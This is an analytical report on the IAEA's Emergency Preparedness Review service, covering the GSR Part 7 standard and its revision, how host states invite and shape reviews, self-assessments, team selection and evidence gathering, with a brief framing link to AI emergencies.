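# International peer review of national nuclear emergency preparedness by the IAEA, and its use for AI emergencies

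## What the IAEA reviews and against which standard

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), based in Vienna, is the intergovernmental organisation for the peaceful use of nuclear technology and has worked under its present Statute since 1957. It is best known for its inspectors, who check that states are not turning nuclear material into weapons. The agency also writes safety standards and, when a government asks, sends foreign experts to compare that country's arrangements with them. One of these services, the Emergency Preparedness Review (EPREV), has covered preparations for nuclear and radiological emergencies since 1999. It is a peer review in which experts from other states assess the host country's arrangements and give non-binding advice. EPREV interests people thinking about emergencies caused by AI because it is a working example of governments letting outsiders examine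 how well they would cope with a disaster.

The IAEA runs EPREV from its Incident and Emergency Centre, the office that would handle the agency's side of a real accident. According to Counter-IED Report's *From Preparedness to Resilience*, the centre operates around the clock, with 29 permanent experts and more than 200 other staff on standby. In a set of slides, the IAEA (2024) divides its emergency work into two parts. During an emergency, it passes notifications between governments, informs the public, assesses how the situation may develop, arranges help for states that ask for it and coordinates the other international bodies. Between emergencies, it drafts standards, trains national staff and conducts EPREVs. Because the people who organise the reviews also help write the standards and teach states how to meet them, their relationship with a host state is probably closer to coaching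 than to auditing.

Any member state can ask for a review, according to the IAEA's *Emergency Preparedness Review (EPREV) Service* page, and a review can be useful even to a country without nuclear power plants. Latvia has no nuclear power plants, but its hospitals, laboratories and factories use radiation sources, and Nuclear Engineering International's *IAEA reviews Latvia's safety framework* describes a ten-day mission there.

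The agency ran the service for 19 years before publishing guidelines for it, the *Emergency Preparedness Review (EPREV) Guidelines* (2018). That edition still seems to be current. In the IAEA's *Nuclear and Radiation Safety* (2025), a report to the agency's General Conference, the Director General named two sets of review guidelines under revision, both from 2014 and neither for EPREV.

### The standard

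EPREV teams work from GSR Part 7 (General Safety Requirements), which the IAEA published in 2015 to replace a 2002 standard. Eleven other international organisations co-sponsor it, including the World Health Organization and Interpol. The IAEA's safety standards have three layers. The Safety Fundamentals, at the top, are a short list of principles, the ninth of which is that there must be arrangements for nuclear and radiation emergencies. The Safety Requirements, which include GSR Part 7, are the middle layer and are written as "shall" statements. The Safety Guides, at the bottom, recommend ways of meeting the requirements. Reviewers read GSR Part 7 together with guides on topics such as the criteria for taking protective action and ending an emergency.

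The document has 26 numbered requirements, and an EPREV uses 25. The IAEA leaves out Requirement 3 because it concerns the duties of international organisations, for which no host state can answer. The other 25 fall into three groups:

- Four are general, and a state has to meet them before it can plan effectively. Under Requirement 4, for instance, the government must see to it that somebody assesses the hazards: which facilities, activities and sources in the country could cause an emergency, and how bad it could be.
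- Fourteen concern the functions of a response. Requirement 7 is about recognising an emergency and raising the alarm. A plant operator must be able to detect that something has gone wrong, classify it and notify the authorities outside the fence, who in turn need a contact point that answers at any hour.
- Seven concern infrastructure, meaning whatever keeps the response functions usable from one year to the next. Requirement 25, on training, drills and exercises, is typical.

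The work covers more than the 25 numbered requirements. Each is followed by paragraphs of "shall" statements that carry the same weight as the requirement itself, which an IAEA working group thought many users might miss.

Two review teams could apply the same standard differently. The IAEA accepts that a country can meet a requirement in more than one way, and it asks reviewers to use their judgement and allow for national circumstances. Reviewers are also influenced by how things are done in their own countries. The IAEA therefore assigns every mission a coordinator from its own staff, whose job includes keeping interpretations consistent from one country to the next.

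How much a state must do depends on what could go wrong there. GSR Part 7 sorts hazards into five emergency preparedness categories:

- Category I: facilities where an accident could cause severe radiation injuries beyond the site boundary, such as a nuclear power plant.
- Category II: facilities where an accident could expose people off the site enough to call for measures such as sheltering or evacuation, but not enough to cause those severe injuries. Some research reactors belong here.
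- Category III: facilities where an accident could call for protective action on the site but not outside it, such as an industrial irradiation plant or some hospitals.
- Category IV: activities and acts that could cause an emergency in a place nobody can predict, such as the transport of a radioactive source, or the theft of one.
- Category V: areas of one country that lie within the emergency planning zones or distances of a category I or II facility in another. Luxembourg, a few kilometres from the French power plant at Cattenom, is an example.

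Even a country with no power reactor, such as Latvia, has reason to request a review, because a strong radioactive source in a hospital or on a lorry is enough to put it in categories III and IV.

### The revision, working number DS558

The IAEA expects a standard of this kind to last about ten years. In November 2022 its Emergency Preparedness and Response Standards Committee approved planning for a new edition. According to the February 2025 version of the IAEA's *Document Preparation Profile (DPP)* (2025), the formal plan for the work, three working groups collected criticism of the 2015 text. Four outside experts then reviewed the text separately and agreed that it needed updating and simplifying. A further group considered whether to amend the text, rewrite it within its present structure, or rewrite and restructure it. In November 2024 the committee chose to rewrite and restructure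 it.

Much of the criticism was about usability. Users found the text repetitive and said its division into general, functional and infrastructure requirements did not help them navigate it. More fundamentally, the working groups found that the standard mainly addresses nuclear regulators, and the February plan notes that national civil protection services and disaster recovery agencies do not appear in it. This is a surprising gap in a standard on emergencies, since those bodies would do much of the work outside the plant.

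The new structure met resistance. The Commission on Safety Standards, a body of senior regulators that oversees the whole series, discussed it in May 2025, and in tracked changes dated 3 June the IAEA added that the current structure "will be preserved". The plan had changed again by 17 June, when the IAEA's draft had a new table of contents running from preparedness through response to the transition out of an emergency. Comments continued into the autumn. The IAEA's table of replies, dated 28 November 2025, shows that the agency accepted a request to put more of the committee's earlier reasoning on record.

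Spain's nuclear regulator, the CSN (2025), reported that the Commission approved the proposed revision in December 2025. Its Russian counterpart, Rostechnadzor (2025), published a list of approvals from the same meeting that does not include DS558. Most likely, the Commission approved the plan for the revision, and no new text exists yet. This fits *DS558*, a tracking page by the German technical safety organisation GRS, which lists the project at step 4 of the IAEA's procedure, when the plan goes to the Commission. The CSN's (2026) account of the Commission's next meeting does not mention the project.

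The revision of the standard has ten steps left. The IAEA's timetable has drafting beginning in early 2026, member states commenting in early 2028 and publication in the second quarter of 2030. Publication might come sooner, because the Commission has backed proposals to cut two rounds of review to one and the comment period from 120 days to 60, according to Rostechnadzor. Until then, EPREV teams will presumably keep reviewing countries against the 2015 text. The revision may change the current count of four general, fourteen functional and seven infrastructure requirements, and one working group has already marked Requirement 3, which reviewers skip, as a candidate for deletion.

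### How far the standard binds

Article III of the IAEA's Statute authorises the agency to establish safety standards and to provide for their application. The standards bind the IAEA in its own operations and states in operations that the agency assists. Beyond that, they have legal force in a country only if its legislature or regulator gives it to them. Many countries do this at least in part. According to the CSN, most member states use the standards as a reference when they write or change their regulations.

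This status explains why no state is formally obliged to host an EPREV, even though Requirement 26, on quality management, calls for international appraisals. Under that requirement, a government must ensure that there is a programme for keeping its emergency arrangements reliable, and the programme "shall" include "periodic and independent appraisals, including participation in international appraisals". The "shall" sets out what a state must do to conform to GSR Part 7, and for most states and most purposes, conforming is voluntary.

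Even a state that takes the requirement seriously has some discretion over when and how to apply it. The standard sets no interval for "periodic", and the IAEA describes hosting an EPREV only as "one way" to apply Requirement 26, so a government could point to some other international review. A country that has never invited foreign reviewers plainly does not meet the standard. But this may well go unrecorded outside the country, because foreign reviewers would be the people best placed to record it.

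### What EPREV leaves to others

An EPREV covers every level of a response, from ministries to local services and plant operators, and the IAEA emphasizes whether their arrangements fit together. The IAEA presents EPREV as its only review of national emergency arrangements as a whole. Several of its other services each cover one aspect of emergencies.

| Service | What it reviews | Where it touches emergencies | Recent hosts |
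|---|---|---|---|
| EPREV | A country's arrangements for nuclear and radiological emergencies | Throughout | Latvia |
| OSART (Operational Safety Review Team) | The operation of a nuclear power plant | The plant's own, on-site arrangements | Hungary, Belgium |
| IRRS (Integrated Regulatory Review Service) | A country's nuclear regulator and the legal framework it works in | Module 10, on emergency preparedness and response | Ghana, China |
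| INSARR (Integrated Safety Assessment of Research Reactors) | A research reactor | EPREV teams may receive its reports as background | Bolivia, Malaysia |
| SEDO (Safety Evaluation of Fuel Cycle Facilities During Operation) | A plant that makes or processes nuclear fuel | EPREV teams may receive its reports as background | Romania |

EPREV is small compared with the IAEA's two main review services, IRRS and OSART. For the twelve months to June 2025, the IAEA reported six IRRS missions and four OSART missions, not counting follow-ups. For EPREV, it reported only preparations for one mission, to Latvia.

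To avoid overlap between its reviews, the IAEA excludes two large subjects from EPREV. The first is the details of emergency law and regulation, which the IRRS covers. Nuclear Engineering International's *IAEA reviews China's nuclear safety framework* reported, for instance, that an IRRS team in China looked at emergency preparedness alongside licensing, inspection and enforcement. The second is arrangements inside nuclear power plants, which OSART covers. An EPREV team may well visit a plant, but it examines the plant's links with the outside, such as whether a warning from the control room would reach the authorities. The division makes administrative sense, but it means that different teams, possibly years apart, judge the on-site and off-site parts of a single response, so readers can learn very little about the on-site part from a favourable EPREV.

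The review covers arrangements for floods, fires and chemical accidents only where those arrangements would also serve in a nuclear or radiological emergency. It considers terrorism and sabotage only as possible causes of such an emergency, so a team can examine what would happen after an attack on a reactor but not how well the guards would repel it. The host can narrow the scope further, for example to particular preparedness categories.

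An EPREV examines a state's arrangements and capabilities but not its handling of actual emergencies, which is the most important exclusion for judging readiness. Under Requirement 19, the state itself must analyse an emergency and the response once it is over, and the IAEA rules out using an EPREV for this purpose. However, the documents a host sends in advance should include its after-action reports from earlier emergencies and its evaluations of exercises, so reviewers learn about such events largely from the host's own account.

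### Peer review and safeguards

The IAEA also carries out safeguards inspections, and people who confuse these with an EPREV expect too much of an EPREV. Under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), states without nuclear weapons must conclude safeguards agreements with the IAEA. A state declares its nuclear material, and inspectors count and measure it, take samples, check seals and cameras, and compare the results with the declaration. These checks are verification in the strict sense because they are meant to give other states evidence they can rely on even if the inspected government is lying.

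Unlike an inspection, an EPREV takes place at the host's request. The host also helps set the scope and supplies most of the documents, and the reviewers assume that it wants to improve. Their method makes sense on that assumption, but it includes nothing like the seals and samples an inspector could use to catch a host hiding a weakness.

The two also differ in what happens when a state does not cooperate. In a resolution of 10 June 2026, the Board of Governors of the IAEA (2026) based the agency's work in Iran on the country's safeguards agreement and on UN Security Council resolutions. The Director General sent his findings, in the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran (GOV/2026/8)* (2026), to the Board and, in parallel, to the Security Council. These arrangements do not guarantee access. The Director General of the IAEA (2026) told the Board in June 2026 that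 the agency had stopped all verification in the field in Iran that February. But because Iran has a legal duty to accept inspection, the interruption was itself a matter for the Board. The agency has nothing comparable to report when a state never asks for an EPREV.

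## Inviting a review and setting its limits

A request for an EPREV normally comes from the state's Permanent Mission to the international organisations in Vienna. Under the IAEA's guidelines, the state must propose dates, a scope and a way of paying for the visit, and list the organisations that would take part. It also names a senior official, the host coordinator, to deal with the agency from then on. The head of the IAEA's safety and security department replies by letter and appoints a coordinator for the agency.

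The host has therefore proposed most of the terms before any outsider has looked at its arrangements. The two sides then negotiate over that proposal for months, probably gently, since both want the mission to go ahead.

| When | Step | What the host decides or agrees to |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | Formal request | Preferred dates, proposed scope and funding, participating organisations |
| Before the IAEA accepts | Self-assessment | Its own ratings, and how confidential they are |
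| At least six months before the mission | Preparatory meeting | Dates, categories, sites, translation, press arrangements |
| Within a month of that meeting | Final terms of reference | The agreed text |
| Three to four months before the mission | Choice of reviewers | Team members and any observers |
| Two months before | Delivery of documents | Which documents it marks as restricted |
| Two weeks before | Final schedule | The order of interviews and visits |

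### The self-assessment

Before the IAEA accepts a request, the host rates its own arrangements against GSR Part 7. The IAEA's *Peer Review Service*, a description of EPREV from around 2010, already listed a completed self-assessment as a prerequisite. Since 2016, according to the IAEA (2019), hosts have had to complete it in the Emergency Preparedness and Response Information Management System (EPRIMS), the agency's online system for member states.

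The host is supposed to involve every organisation with a part in the response and to cite the documents behind its ratings. Unless the IAEA coordinator agrees otherwise, it also has to cover every preparedness category that applies to the country, even if it wants the visiting team to look at only one. This rule is sensible because it gives the agency at least the host's own account of whatever the mission will leave out.

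For each requirement the host picks one of six levels:

1. Fully met.
2. Almost fully met.
3. Partly met, with a fairly minor gap and an action plan to close it.
4. Partly met, with a "somewhat significant" gap and an action plan to close it.
5. Partly met, with a very significant gap.
6. No arrangement, and no initiative to create one.

The scale combines the size of a gap with whether a plan exists to close it, so a state with a modest gap and no plan has no obvious level to choose. Neither does a state that has no arrangement yet but has started work on one. The guidelines also do not define "somewhat significant", so two careful governments could rate the same arrangement differently. This probably matters little when a country uses the ratings to find out what needs work, but it is a serious problem for anyone using them to rank countries.

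The IAEA coordinator uses the self-assessment ratings to see which areas need a closer look and what kinds of expert to recruit. The review team also receives the self-assessment, but under the guidelines it does not evaluate the ratings. A state could rate a requirement as fully met and then receive a recommendation on it. Nobody has to record how often this happens, although such a record would show how far governments overrate themselves.

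The IAEA reported that by June 2025, 142 states had appointed national EPRIMS coordinators and the system held 2,159 published modules, the units in which states submit their self-assessments. The number of coordinators suggests nearly universal participation, though appointing one takes a government almost no effort. The modules average about 15 per state, and some states may well have completed many more than others. The total had grown by only 40 in a year, although that figure does not count updates to existing modules. EPRIMS also had just 562 users, or about four for each state with a coordinator. With so few users, it seems unlikely that ministries, fire services, hospitals and plant operators all contribute, unless most of them do so through one official's account.

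Even a complete set of modules would only be a state's own description of its preparedness. The IAEA usefully searches EPRIMS for trends and for places where countries need help. But a state can fill in every module without any foreign expert asking to see a phone list or a training record.

### Deferral

After receiving a country's self-assessment, the IAEA may postpone the mission if it thinks training or other practical help would do more for the country than a review. It can arrange that help first, normally through its Department of Technical Cooperation. This is reasonable because if a government has just reported that it has no national plan, a ten-day review by foreign experts isn't needed to confirm that.

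However, deferral also means that published EPREV reports will tend to give too favourable a picture of the world's arrangements. The states with the weakest arrangements are the most likely to drop out before anyone writes a report on them. The guidelines do not require anyone to announce a deferral, so outsiders cannot estimate how far the reports are skewed.

### Agreeing the terms of reference

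If the mission goes ahead, the team leader and the IAEA coordinator normally travel to the host country for a two-day preparatory meeting with the host coordinator and senior people from the main organisations involved. By then the host should have had sample terms of reference for at least a month. The IAEA's model text describes a mission as "verifying" the host's arrangements against GSR Part 7. That word overstates the process, because the same text leaves most of the conditions for the IAEA and the host to settle between them.

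The host has a lot of control over when the review happens. It can ask for a mission just after a reform, or just before a new plant opens, and then has months to prepare. A surprise visit would hardly work, since the team has to interview people from ministries, plants and local services within a week or two, and those people need to be available. But this means the reviewers see the system when its documents are up to date and the right people are present. They learn much less about how it would cope with an emergency that came without warning, such as on a Sunday night.

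The parties also decide which preparedness categories the mission will cover. A narrow mission is cheaper and quicker, especially in a large country. Whatever facilities the host selects, the IAEA requires the review to include the whole framework around them, from local responders to national government. A host can leave out hospitals and transport and ask only about power plants, for example, but the review must still cover the interior ministry. A narrow mission will miss weaknesses in the excluded categories. It may also miss cases where two categories depend on the same people, as when one small radiation laboratory would have to deal with both a reactor accident and a stolen source.

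Long journeys take time from a short mission, so the IAEA wants planners to choose sites sparingly and with the self-assessment in mind. Using the self-assessment makes it somewhat harder for a host to show only its best sites. If the host has rated its medical response poorly, for example, the team has a reason to visit a hospital. This protection is limited because the host assigns the ratings and the sites are not chosen at random, so the team can infer little about other control rooms from visiting one that is well run. The parties should also decide at the preparatory meeting whether the reviewers will watch an exercise. The agency discourages this unless it is included in the scope at that stage, mainly because it would take up the reviewers' time.

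The IAEA recruits the reviewers in consultation with the host, and they normally agree on the names early enough to allow time for visas and security clearances. Observers can join if the host coordinator agrees, so a neighbouring state has no right to send one. Some observers are future reviewers learning the work, so a refusal does not necessarily mean that the host has something to hide.

Language also limits what reviewers can read. For each document, the host and the IAEA choose between a full English translation, a summary and a translation of selected parts. Under the model terms of reference, the host supplies its laws, national hazard assessment and national emergency plan in English. For the emergency plans of individual facilities and organisations, it translates only the table of contents and the sections on assessing an emergency and on links between the site and outside authorities.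 It need only provide a list of detailed procedures in English, and reviewers can ask for particular ones during the visit. If they cannot read a document, a local official explains it orally.

Translating everything would be slow and expensive, and most of it would go unread. But contradictions between a national plan and a local procedure, such as two different evacuation distances or a duty that each side thinks belongs to the other, are likely to be in the untranslated pages. The IAEA partly addresses this by asking that at least one team member speak the host's language, and that person presumably has to read much of the untranslated material.

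The host also marks the documents that must stay restricted, and the two coordinators agree on who may handle them. These restrictions protect security, because an attacker can learn from an emergency plan where responders will gather, which roads they need and how long they will take. But outside readers may be unable to tell whether a report omits a subject because the arrangements were sound or because the details were secret. The host has other rights over the finished report, including the right to ask that it stay unpublished.

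The guidelines cover funding only briefly. Under the model terms, the host arranges and pays for travel inside the country and provides a workroom, but the terms don't specify who pays for the experts' flights and hotels. For poorer states, a donor often pays. The IAEA carried out missions to Ghana, Kenya, Nigeria, South Africa and Tanzania under one of its technical cooperation projects, with support from the European Union. Without such help, the service would probably reach only countries that could afford it. But because the list of reviewed states partly reflects what donors were willing to fund, it is a poor guide to where the need was greatest.

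### Full and limited scope in practice

Slovenia, which has one nuclear power plant, hosted a full-scope mission in 2017, according to the European Nuclear Society's *IAEA Concluded A Successful EPREV Mission in Slovenia*. Canada's mission in June 2019 focused on emergencies at nuclear power plants, as World Nuclear News reported in *IAEA assesses emergency preparedness in Canada* (2019). Both countries can say they have hosted an EPREV, but the Slovenian review is more relevant to how well a country would handle a radioactive source lost from a hospital. Readers need to check the terms of reference to learn this.

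Russia limited its reviews by region. The training slides in the IAEA's *Assessment of National EPR Capabilities* (2013) list two Russian missions, one confined to the Murmansk region in 2007 and the other to the Archangelsk region in 2011. Both regions have many nuclear-powered ships and the yards that service them, so they were reasonable places to start, but neither mission assessed Russia's national arrangements as a whole. The 2018 guidelines discuss narrowing a mission by preparedness category and do not mention regions, so a regional mission might be harder to arrange today.

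The sites chosen for a mission to Finland that ended on 2 September 2026 suggest a broad scope. *Finland's readiness for nuclear emergencies assessed by IAEA* (World Nuclear News, 2026) lists both of the country's nuclear power plants, a hospital training centre for radiation and similar casualties, food safety laboratories, Helsinki's rescue department and a civil defence shelter. The team also interviewed the main government and emergency authorities during the ten-day mission.

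Latvia's mission in October 2025 lasted ten days too, with a team of six, according to World Nuclear News' *Latvia's nuclear emergency preparedness reviewed by IAEA*. Finland has five power reactors, whereas Latvia has none, and its research reactor has been shut since 1998, as Nuclear Engineering International noted. Canada's mission took eleven days. The guidelines allow for 6 to 12 days, so a larger task can lengthen a visit only a little. In a country with a large nuclear industry, reviewers will have to look at each part more briefly, or the host will have to narrow the scope, as Canada did.

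### How many states have asked

The IAEA's slides from 2013 list every mission up to the end of 2012:

| Year | Host |
|---|---|
| 1999 | Indonesia |
| 2004 | Indonesia (follow-up) |
| 2006 | Qatar |
| 2007 | Egypt, Russia (Murmansk region), Tajikistan |
| 2008 | Kyrgyzstan, Montenegro, Tunisia, Uzbekistan |
| 2009 | Macedonia, Malaysia |
| 2010 | Azerbaijan, Belarus, Philippines, Qatar (follow-up), Romania, Thailand |
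| 2011 | Albania, Estonia, Georgia, Latvia, Pakistan, Russia (Archangelsk region) |
| 2012 | Armenia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Croatia, Kazakhstan, Lithuania, Serbia, Uruguay, Vietnam |

That makes 32 missions to 29 countries. Only four of the 29 (Armenia, Pakistan, Romania and Russia) had a working nuclear power plant when the reviewers came. The service carried out a single mission in its first five years and then grew quickly. The Fukushima accident of March 2011 may have helped, but the number of missions had already jumped in 2010. By July 2014 more than 30 states had requested a mission within a decade, according to the IAEA's *Building on a Decade of Emergency Preparedness Review Missions* (2014).

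Missions then became less frequent. In 2019, the service's twentieth year, the IAEA counted a total of 48 missions in 43 countries, about a quarter of its members. This implies about 16 missions in the nearly seven years after the end of 2012, compared with 20 in the three years before. The IAEA conducted two in 2018, to Belarus and Cuba. More of the later hosts had power reactors, including Hungary, which had its first mission in 2016, according to Nuclear Engineering International.

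The pace has not obviously recovered. Morocco hosted a team of six in late 2022, according to *IAEA says Morocco's nuclear emergency response capability is solid; suggests refinements* (2022). The IAEA's *Peer Review and Advisory Services Calendar* for December 2024 to June 2025 lists twelve missions, none of them an EPREV. Latvia hosted an EPREV in October 2025 and Finland in September 2026. Adding these three EPREVs to the 2019 count gives at least 51.

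For comparison, the IAEA's *Nuclear Safety Review 2025* (2025) reports 227 OSART missions to power plants in a little over 40 years, and 167 follow-ups. OSART has run for about twice as long as EPREV had by 2019, and a country can host it once for each of its plants. But every member state could host an EPREV, whereas only about thirty countries operate nuclear power plants, so the gap is larger than the mission counts suggest.

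A state can go many years between reviews. Latvia's 2025 mission came 14 years after its first, which used the standard that GSR Part 7 later replaced.

Most of the largest nuclear states appear not to have hosted an EPREV. The IAEA's lists and reports on individual missions identify 39 of the 43 countries that had hosted one by 2019. Those 39 do not include the United States, China, France, South Korea, Japan, India or the United Kingdom, and no report of a later mission to any of these countries has appeared. One of the seven could be among the four unidentified hosts, but a mission to a country that large would probably have attracted attention.

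These states do not refuse outside review in general. China has hosted an IRRS, as the previous section mentioned, and so has South Korea, where the team also looked at emergency preparedness, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *IAEA assesses Korea’s nuclear safety regulations*. Russia appears in the IAEA's calendar as host of an OSART mission at its Novovoronezh plant in January 2025. (The agency's report for the same period does not include that mission among its four, so counts of IAEA missions are best treated as approximate.)

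But the IAEA's 2013 slides show that an IRRS and an EPREV examine different aspects of emergency preparedness. The IRRS team asks whether the regulator's rules cover the relevant parts of the emergency standard, who sets the requirements that fall outside the regulator's powers, and how the regulator checks that plant operators comply. An EPREV also examines the organisations that would have to respond. A country could therefore do well in an IRRS even if its fire service had never trained with a nearby plant.

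Large nuclear states do supply reviewers. Michael Scott of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has led several EPREV missions, and Olivier Isnard of France's nuclear safety authority led the one to Finland. Officials in both countries know the service well, so ignorance of it is unlikely to explain why neither country is on the list of hosts.

### Why governments ask

Building a first nuclear power plant is the clearest motive for inviting a review. The United Arab Emirates requested a follow-up mission for 2019, when its first plant was nearly complete. Christer Viktorsson, then head of its nuclear regulator, said that hosting EPREVs had been "instrumental" in building the country's emergency system. A government building its first plant must develop expertise quickly and persuade foreign suppliers, lenders and its own public that it can be trusted with a reactor. But the IAEA has found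 that some countries planning a first plant or research reactor tend to invite an IRRS only in the last of the programme's three phases, after they have made many of the basic choices. If they treat EPREV in the same way, reviewers will often arrive too late to influence those choices.

Neighbours' worries may also lead countries to invite a review, though officials seldom say so in public. When Belarus hosted its second mission in 2018, it was building its first nuclear power plant about 50 kilometres from Vilnius, over loud objections from Lithuania. The Murmansk region borders Finland and Norway. In both cases, a visit by foreign experts would have given the host an outside assessment to show its neighbours. This evidence is circumstantial, and Belarus would have had good reasons to want advice even without Lithuania's complaints.

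Officials speak more readily about reputation. Karim Peltonen, a director at STUK, Finland's radiation and nuclear safety authority, said that the 2026 mission demonstrated his country's commitment "to the rule-based world order". After Latvia's mission, a statement reproduced by Energy Jobline (2025) mentioned public confidence and alignment with international standards. Such statements accompany almost every international review and should be discounted somewhat, but they suggest that governments expect to gain credit from inviting reviewers, more or less regardless of what the reviewers find.

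Domestic leverage is probably an underrated motive for inviting a review. The body that hosts an EPREV is usually the nuclear regulator or a small radiation safety office. Its plans depend on the cooperation of the police, the hospitals and the interior ministry, but it rarely has any authority over them. It can, however, put a foreign team's recommendation in front of the cabinet. The IAEA advertises this effect, listing the engagement of senior officials among the benefits of a mission. Peltonen said the findings would help above all with coordination between the organisations involved, and the teams in both Finland and Latvia recommended a national coordinating mechanism. Officials are unlikely to admit that they invited a foreign team to put pressure on colleagues, so the evidence for this motive will always be indirect.

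EU law also obliges member states to invite a peer review of their nuclear regulators, though it does not oblige them to invite an EPREV. If a country receives technical cooperation funds, the IAEA may help it carry out the action plan that results from a mission.

### Why governments hold back

Governments don't have to explain why they never request a review, so their reasons are harder to document, but one is sovereignty. Iran's Permanent Mission in Vienna told the agency's Board that responsibility for nuclear safety "rests exclusively with each State" (*Iran Statement at IAEA BoG*, 2026). Iran was speaking of nuclear safety in general, not of EPREV, and the principle is widely accepted, including by states that welcome reviewers. But a government that emphasises "exclusively" can treat inviting foreign experts as a concession it has no reason to make.

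The work involved is another deterrent. The host has to complete the self-assessment, assemble and partly translate a large set of documents, clear the visitors for access to sensitive sites and release senior staff for interviews. The IAEA advises against adding an exercise to a mission partly because the host's resources may already be "considerably stretched". For a small radiation safety office, hosting a mission could be a large part of a year's work. The host also gets no promise of a solution. Scott, the American team leader, has stressed that a mission does not set out to solve a country's problems and that the state itself must decide how best to act on the recommendations.

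Large nuclear states have the staff for all this, so their reasons are probably different. They run many exercises and may expect to learn little from a handful of visitors in ten days. Some of their most important emergency arrangements overlap with military sites or counterterrorism plans, which they would not want to show to foreigners. They also have more to lose from criticism than Latvia does, and less need for an IAEA mission to show that they take nuclear safety seriously.

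## Choosing the team and gathering evidence

An EPREV team normally has a leader, a coordinator from the IAEA's staff and up to six reviewers. The leader is a senior expert with at least seven years in emergency preparedness and experience of several peer reviews, and has the final say on the findings. The coordinator recruits the team, gets the documents to its members and assembles the draft report. Teams used to be smaller. Around 2010, the IAEA described a basic visit as lasting five days, with a team of three to five people. Some teams are larger than the current norm. The one that reviewed Canada in 2019 had eleven members, according to World Nuclear News.

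The IAEA looks for reviewers who know its standards, have worked with the kinds of facility under review and can write a report in English. It wants a mix of operational, technical and regulatory backgrounds, with an emphasis on people who have put emergency arrangements into practice. Some should also have experience managing complex emergencies that did not involve radiation. The team must include at least one person who has been on an EPREV before and at least one newcomer, to keep up the supply of reviewers.

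Each reviewer takes a home-based course in the year before the mission, covering the procedure, how to conduct a review and how to write up findings. The agency also aims for half of each team to have experience of auditing or evaluation. This matters because someone can be excellent at running an emergency centre and still be bad at judging, from an hour's conversation, whether another centre would work.

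The IAEA's rules call for one team member from the host's region and at least one who speaks its language. A reviewer from a neighbouring country may know how the host's civil defence works, which foreign laboratories it relies on and what the two governments have agreed about warning each other. But the same reviewer may need the goodwill of the host's officials after the mission, or come from a country that is in a dispute with the host. A Lithuanian reviewer in Belarus in 2018 would have known the subject well, but the Belarusian government would have had an easy excuse to dismiss the findings. As a compromise, the IAEA draws most of the other members from further away.

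The selection criteria contain no rule on conflicts of interest. The more likely problem is that reviewers belong to a small profession whose members review one another. David Nodwell, an emergency planner from Ontario, led the 2017 mission to Slovenia with a team that included Finnish expertise, according to the IAEA. Ontario's own arrangements were reviewed two years later, and Slovenia supplied an expert for the 2026 mission to Finland, as World Nuclear News reported. None of this shows that any reviewer was lenient, but reviewers who expect to be reviewed themselves have a reason to be tactful, and recruiting them from distant countries does not remove that reason.

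### Reading before the visit

The host's documents should reach the coordinator at least two months before the mission. Each reviewer checks them against the standard and, at least two weeks before the mission, sends a first-impressions report listing the issues to pursue in the country. The IAEA aims to give reviewers 45 days for this. The two deadlines are only about 45 days apart, so if the host delivers a week late, reviewers have less time to read.

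The agency aims for the first-impressions reports, which reviewers base on documents, to identify half of the priority issues. It apparently expects reviewers to find the rest during the visit.

The IAEA also has a target that the host's self-assessment should already have identified 75 per cent of the problems that lead to recommendations. The agency can check this only by comparing the self-assessment with the final report, so it should have a figure for how much each government overlooked or overrated, even though the review team does not grade the host's ratings. The guidelines do not require the agency to publish that figure. It would be hard to interpret, because a high score could mean that the host was candid or that the reviewers looked mainly at the areas flagged in the self-assessment.

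### Interviews and site visits

Most of the evidence gathered in the country comes from interviews with the government, the regulator, the response organisations and the operators of facilities. The team structures the interviews around the 25 requirements, and before each one it works out which requirements apply to that organisation. Because most requirements involve several organisations, the reviewers' subjects overlap, and two reviewers may hear about the same arrangement from different sides. This overlap is probably the method's greatest strength. For example, a fire service and a ministry can each give a sensible account of who orders an evacuation, and only someone who has heard both will notice that the accounts differ.

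The IAEA's guidelines describe interviews as discussions in which both sides learn something, "not interrogations". When it announced a mission to Nigeria, the IAEA likewise said that EPREVs "are not audits or inspections". Reviewers may give examples of how other countries have met a requirement, as long as their own opinions do not dominate. They also try out possible recommendations on the people they interview. They write factual notes and normally avoid recording, since a recorder could make officials guarded.

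The reviewers' friendly manner is useful because an official who expects advice is more likely to admit a weakness than one who expects a penalty. It works badly with an official who has decided to admit nothing, because the reviewers cannot compel an answer. Outsiders cannot easily tell afterwards whether officials were candid or withheld information. According to the IAEA, team leaders praised the hosts' openness and transparency in both Slovenia and Hungary, and the agency reported the same qualities in Nigeria. Praise given to nearly every host is very weak evidence that any one of them held nothing back.

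To reduce travel, the team holds interviews in a central place where it can, so reviewers do not see where many of the officials work. Site visits partly make up for this. Under the guidelines, only a visit to a place with a role in an emergency counts as a site visit, such as an operations centre, a contamination control point or a nuclear facility. A visit to a ministry's offices does not count. On site, reviewers can look at equipment, watch training or monitoring, and talk to the staff who would do the work. The people in charge of the site know the purpose of the visit beforehand.

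### The daily meeting

Every evening the team meets for no more than an hour. Its members compare what they have heard, look for gaps and contradictions, agree on possible findings and set priorities for the next day. They then work on the report, because it has to be nearly complete before they leave.

The host coordinator or a deputy may observe the team's evening meetings, and the IAEA lists attending them among the host coordinator's responsibilities. The coordinator is normally also at the team's first meeting, where the reviewers present their first impressions. The host can therefore learn the team's concerns before the first interview and, each evening after that, what the team will ask about next.

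The host's presence at these meetings is probably often helpful, because the host can correct reviewers who have misunderstood a law and supply a missing document by the next morning. But it also lets the host warn the next day's interviewees, and reviewers might not voice a suspicion about an organisation in front of the official who arranged their visit to it. An auditor looking for concealment would want to hold at least some of these meetings in private, and the guidelines do not provide for that.

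### Whether to watch an exercise

The IAEA lists direct observation of drills and exercises among its review methods and accepts that an exercise can be "a very effective way" to see emergency organisations at work. It advises against adding one without prior agreement, partly because an exercise would occupy more than one reviewer for much of a day.

If three people watched an exercise for a whole day, they would use about 6 per cent of the time that a full team of eight has for gathering evidence on a ten-day mission. The opening team meeting takes one day and agreeing the draft with the host takes three, which leaves six days, or at most 48 person-days.

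The guidelines' eleven-day sample schedule allows less time for interviews and visits, only from the first afternoon after the opening team meeting to the end of the fifth day. One could also leave out the leader and the coordinator, who have to run the mission.

| Who gathers evidence, and for how long | Person-days | Share taken by three observers for one day |
|---|---|---|
| Eight people for six days | 48 | 6% |
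| Eight people for four and a half days | 36 | 8% |
| Six reviewers for four and a half days | 27 | 11% |

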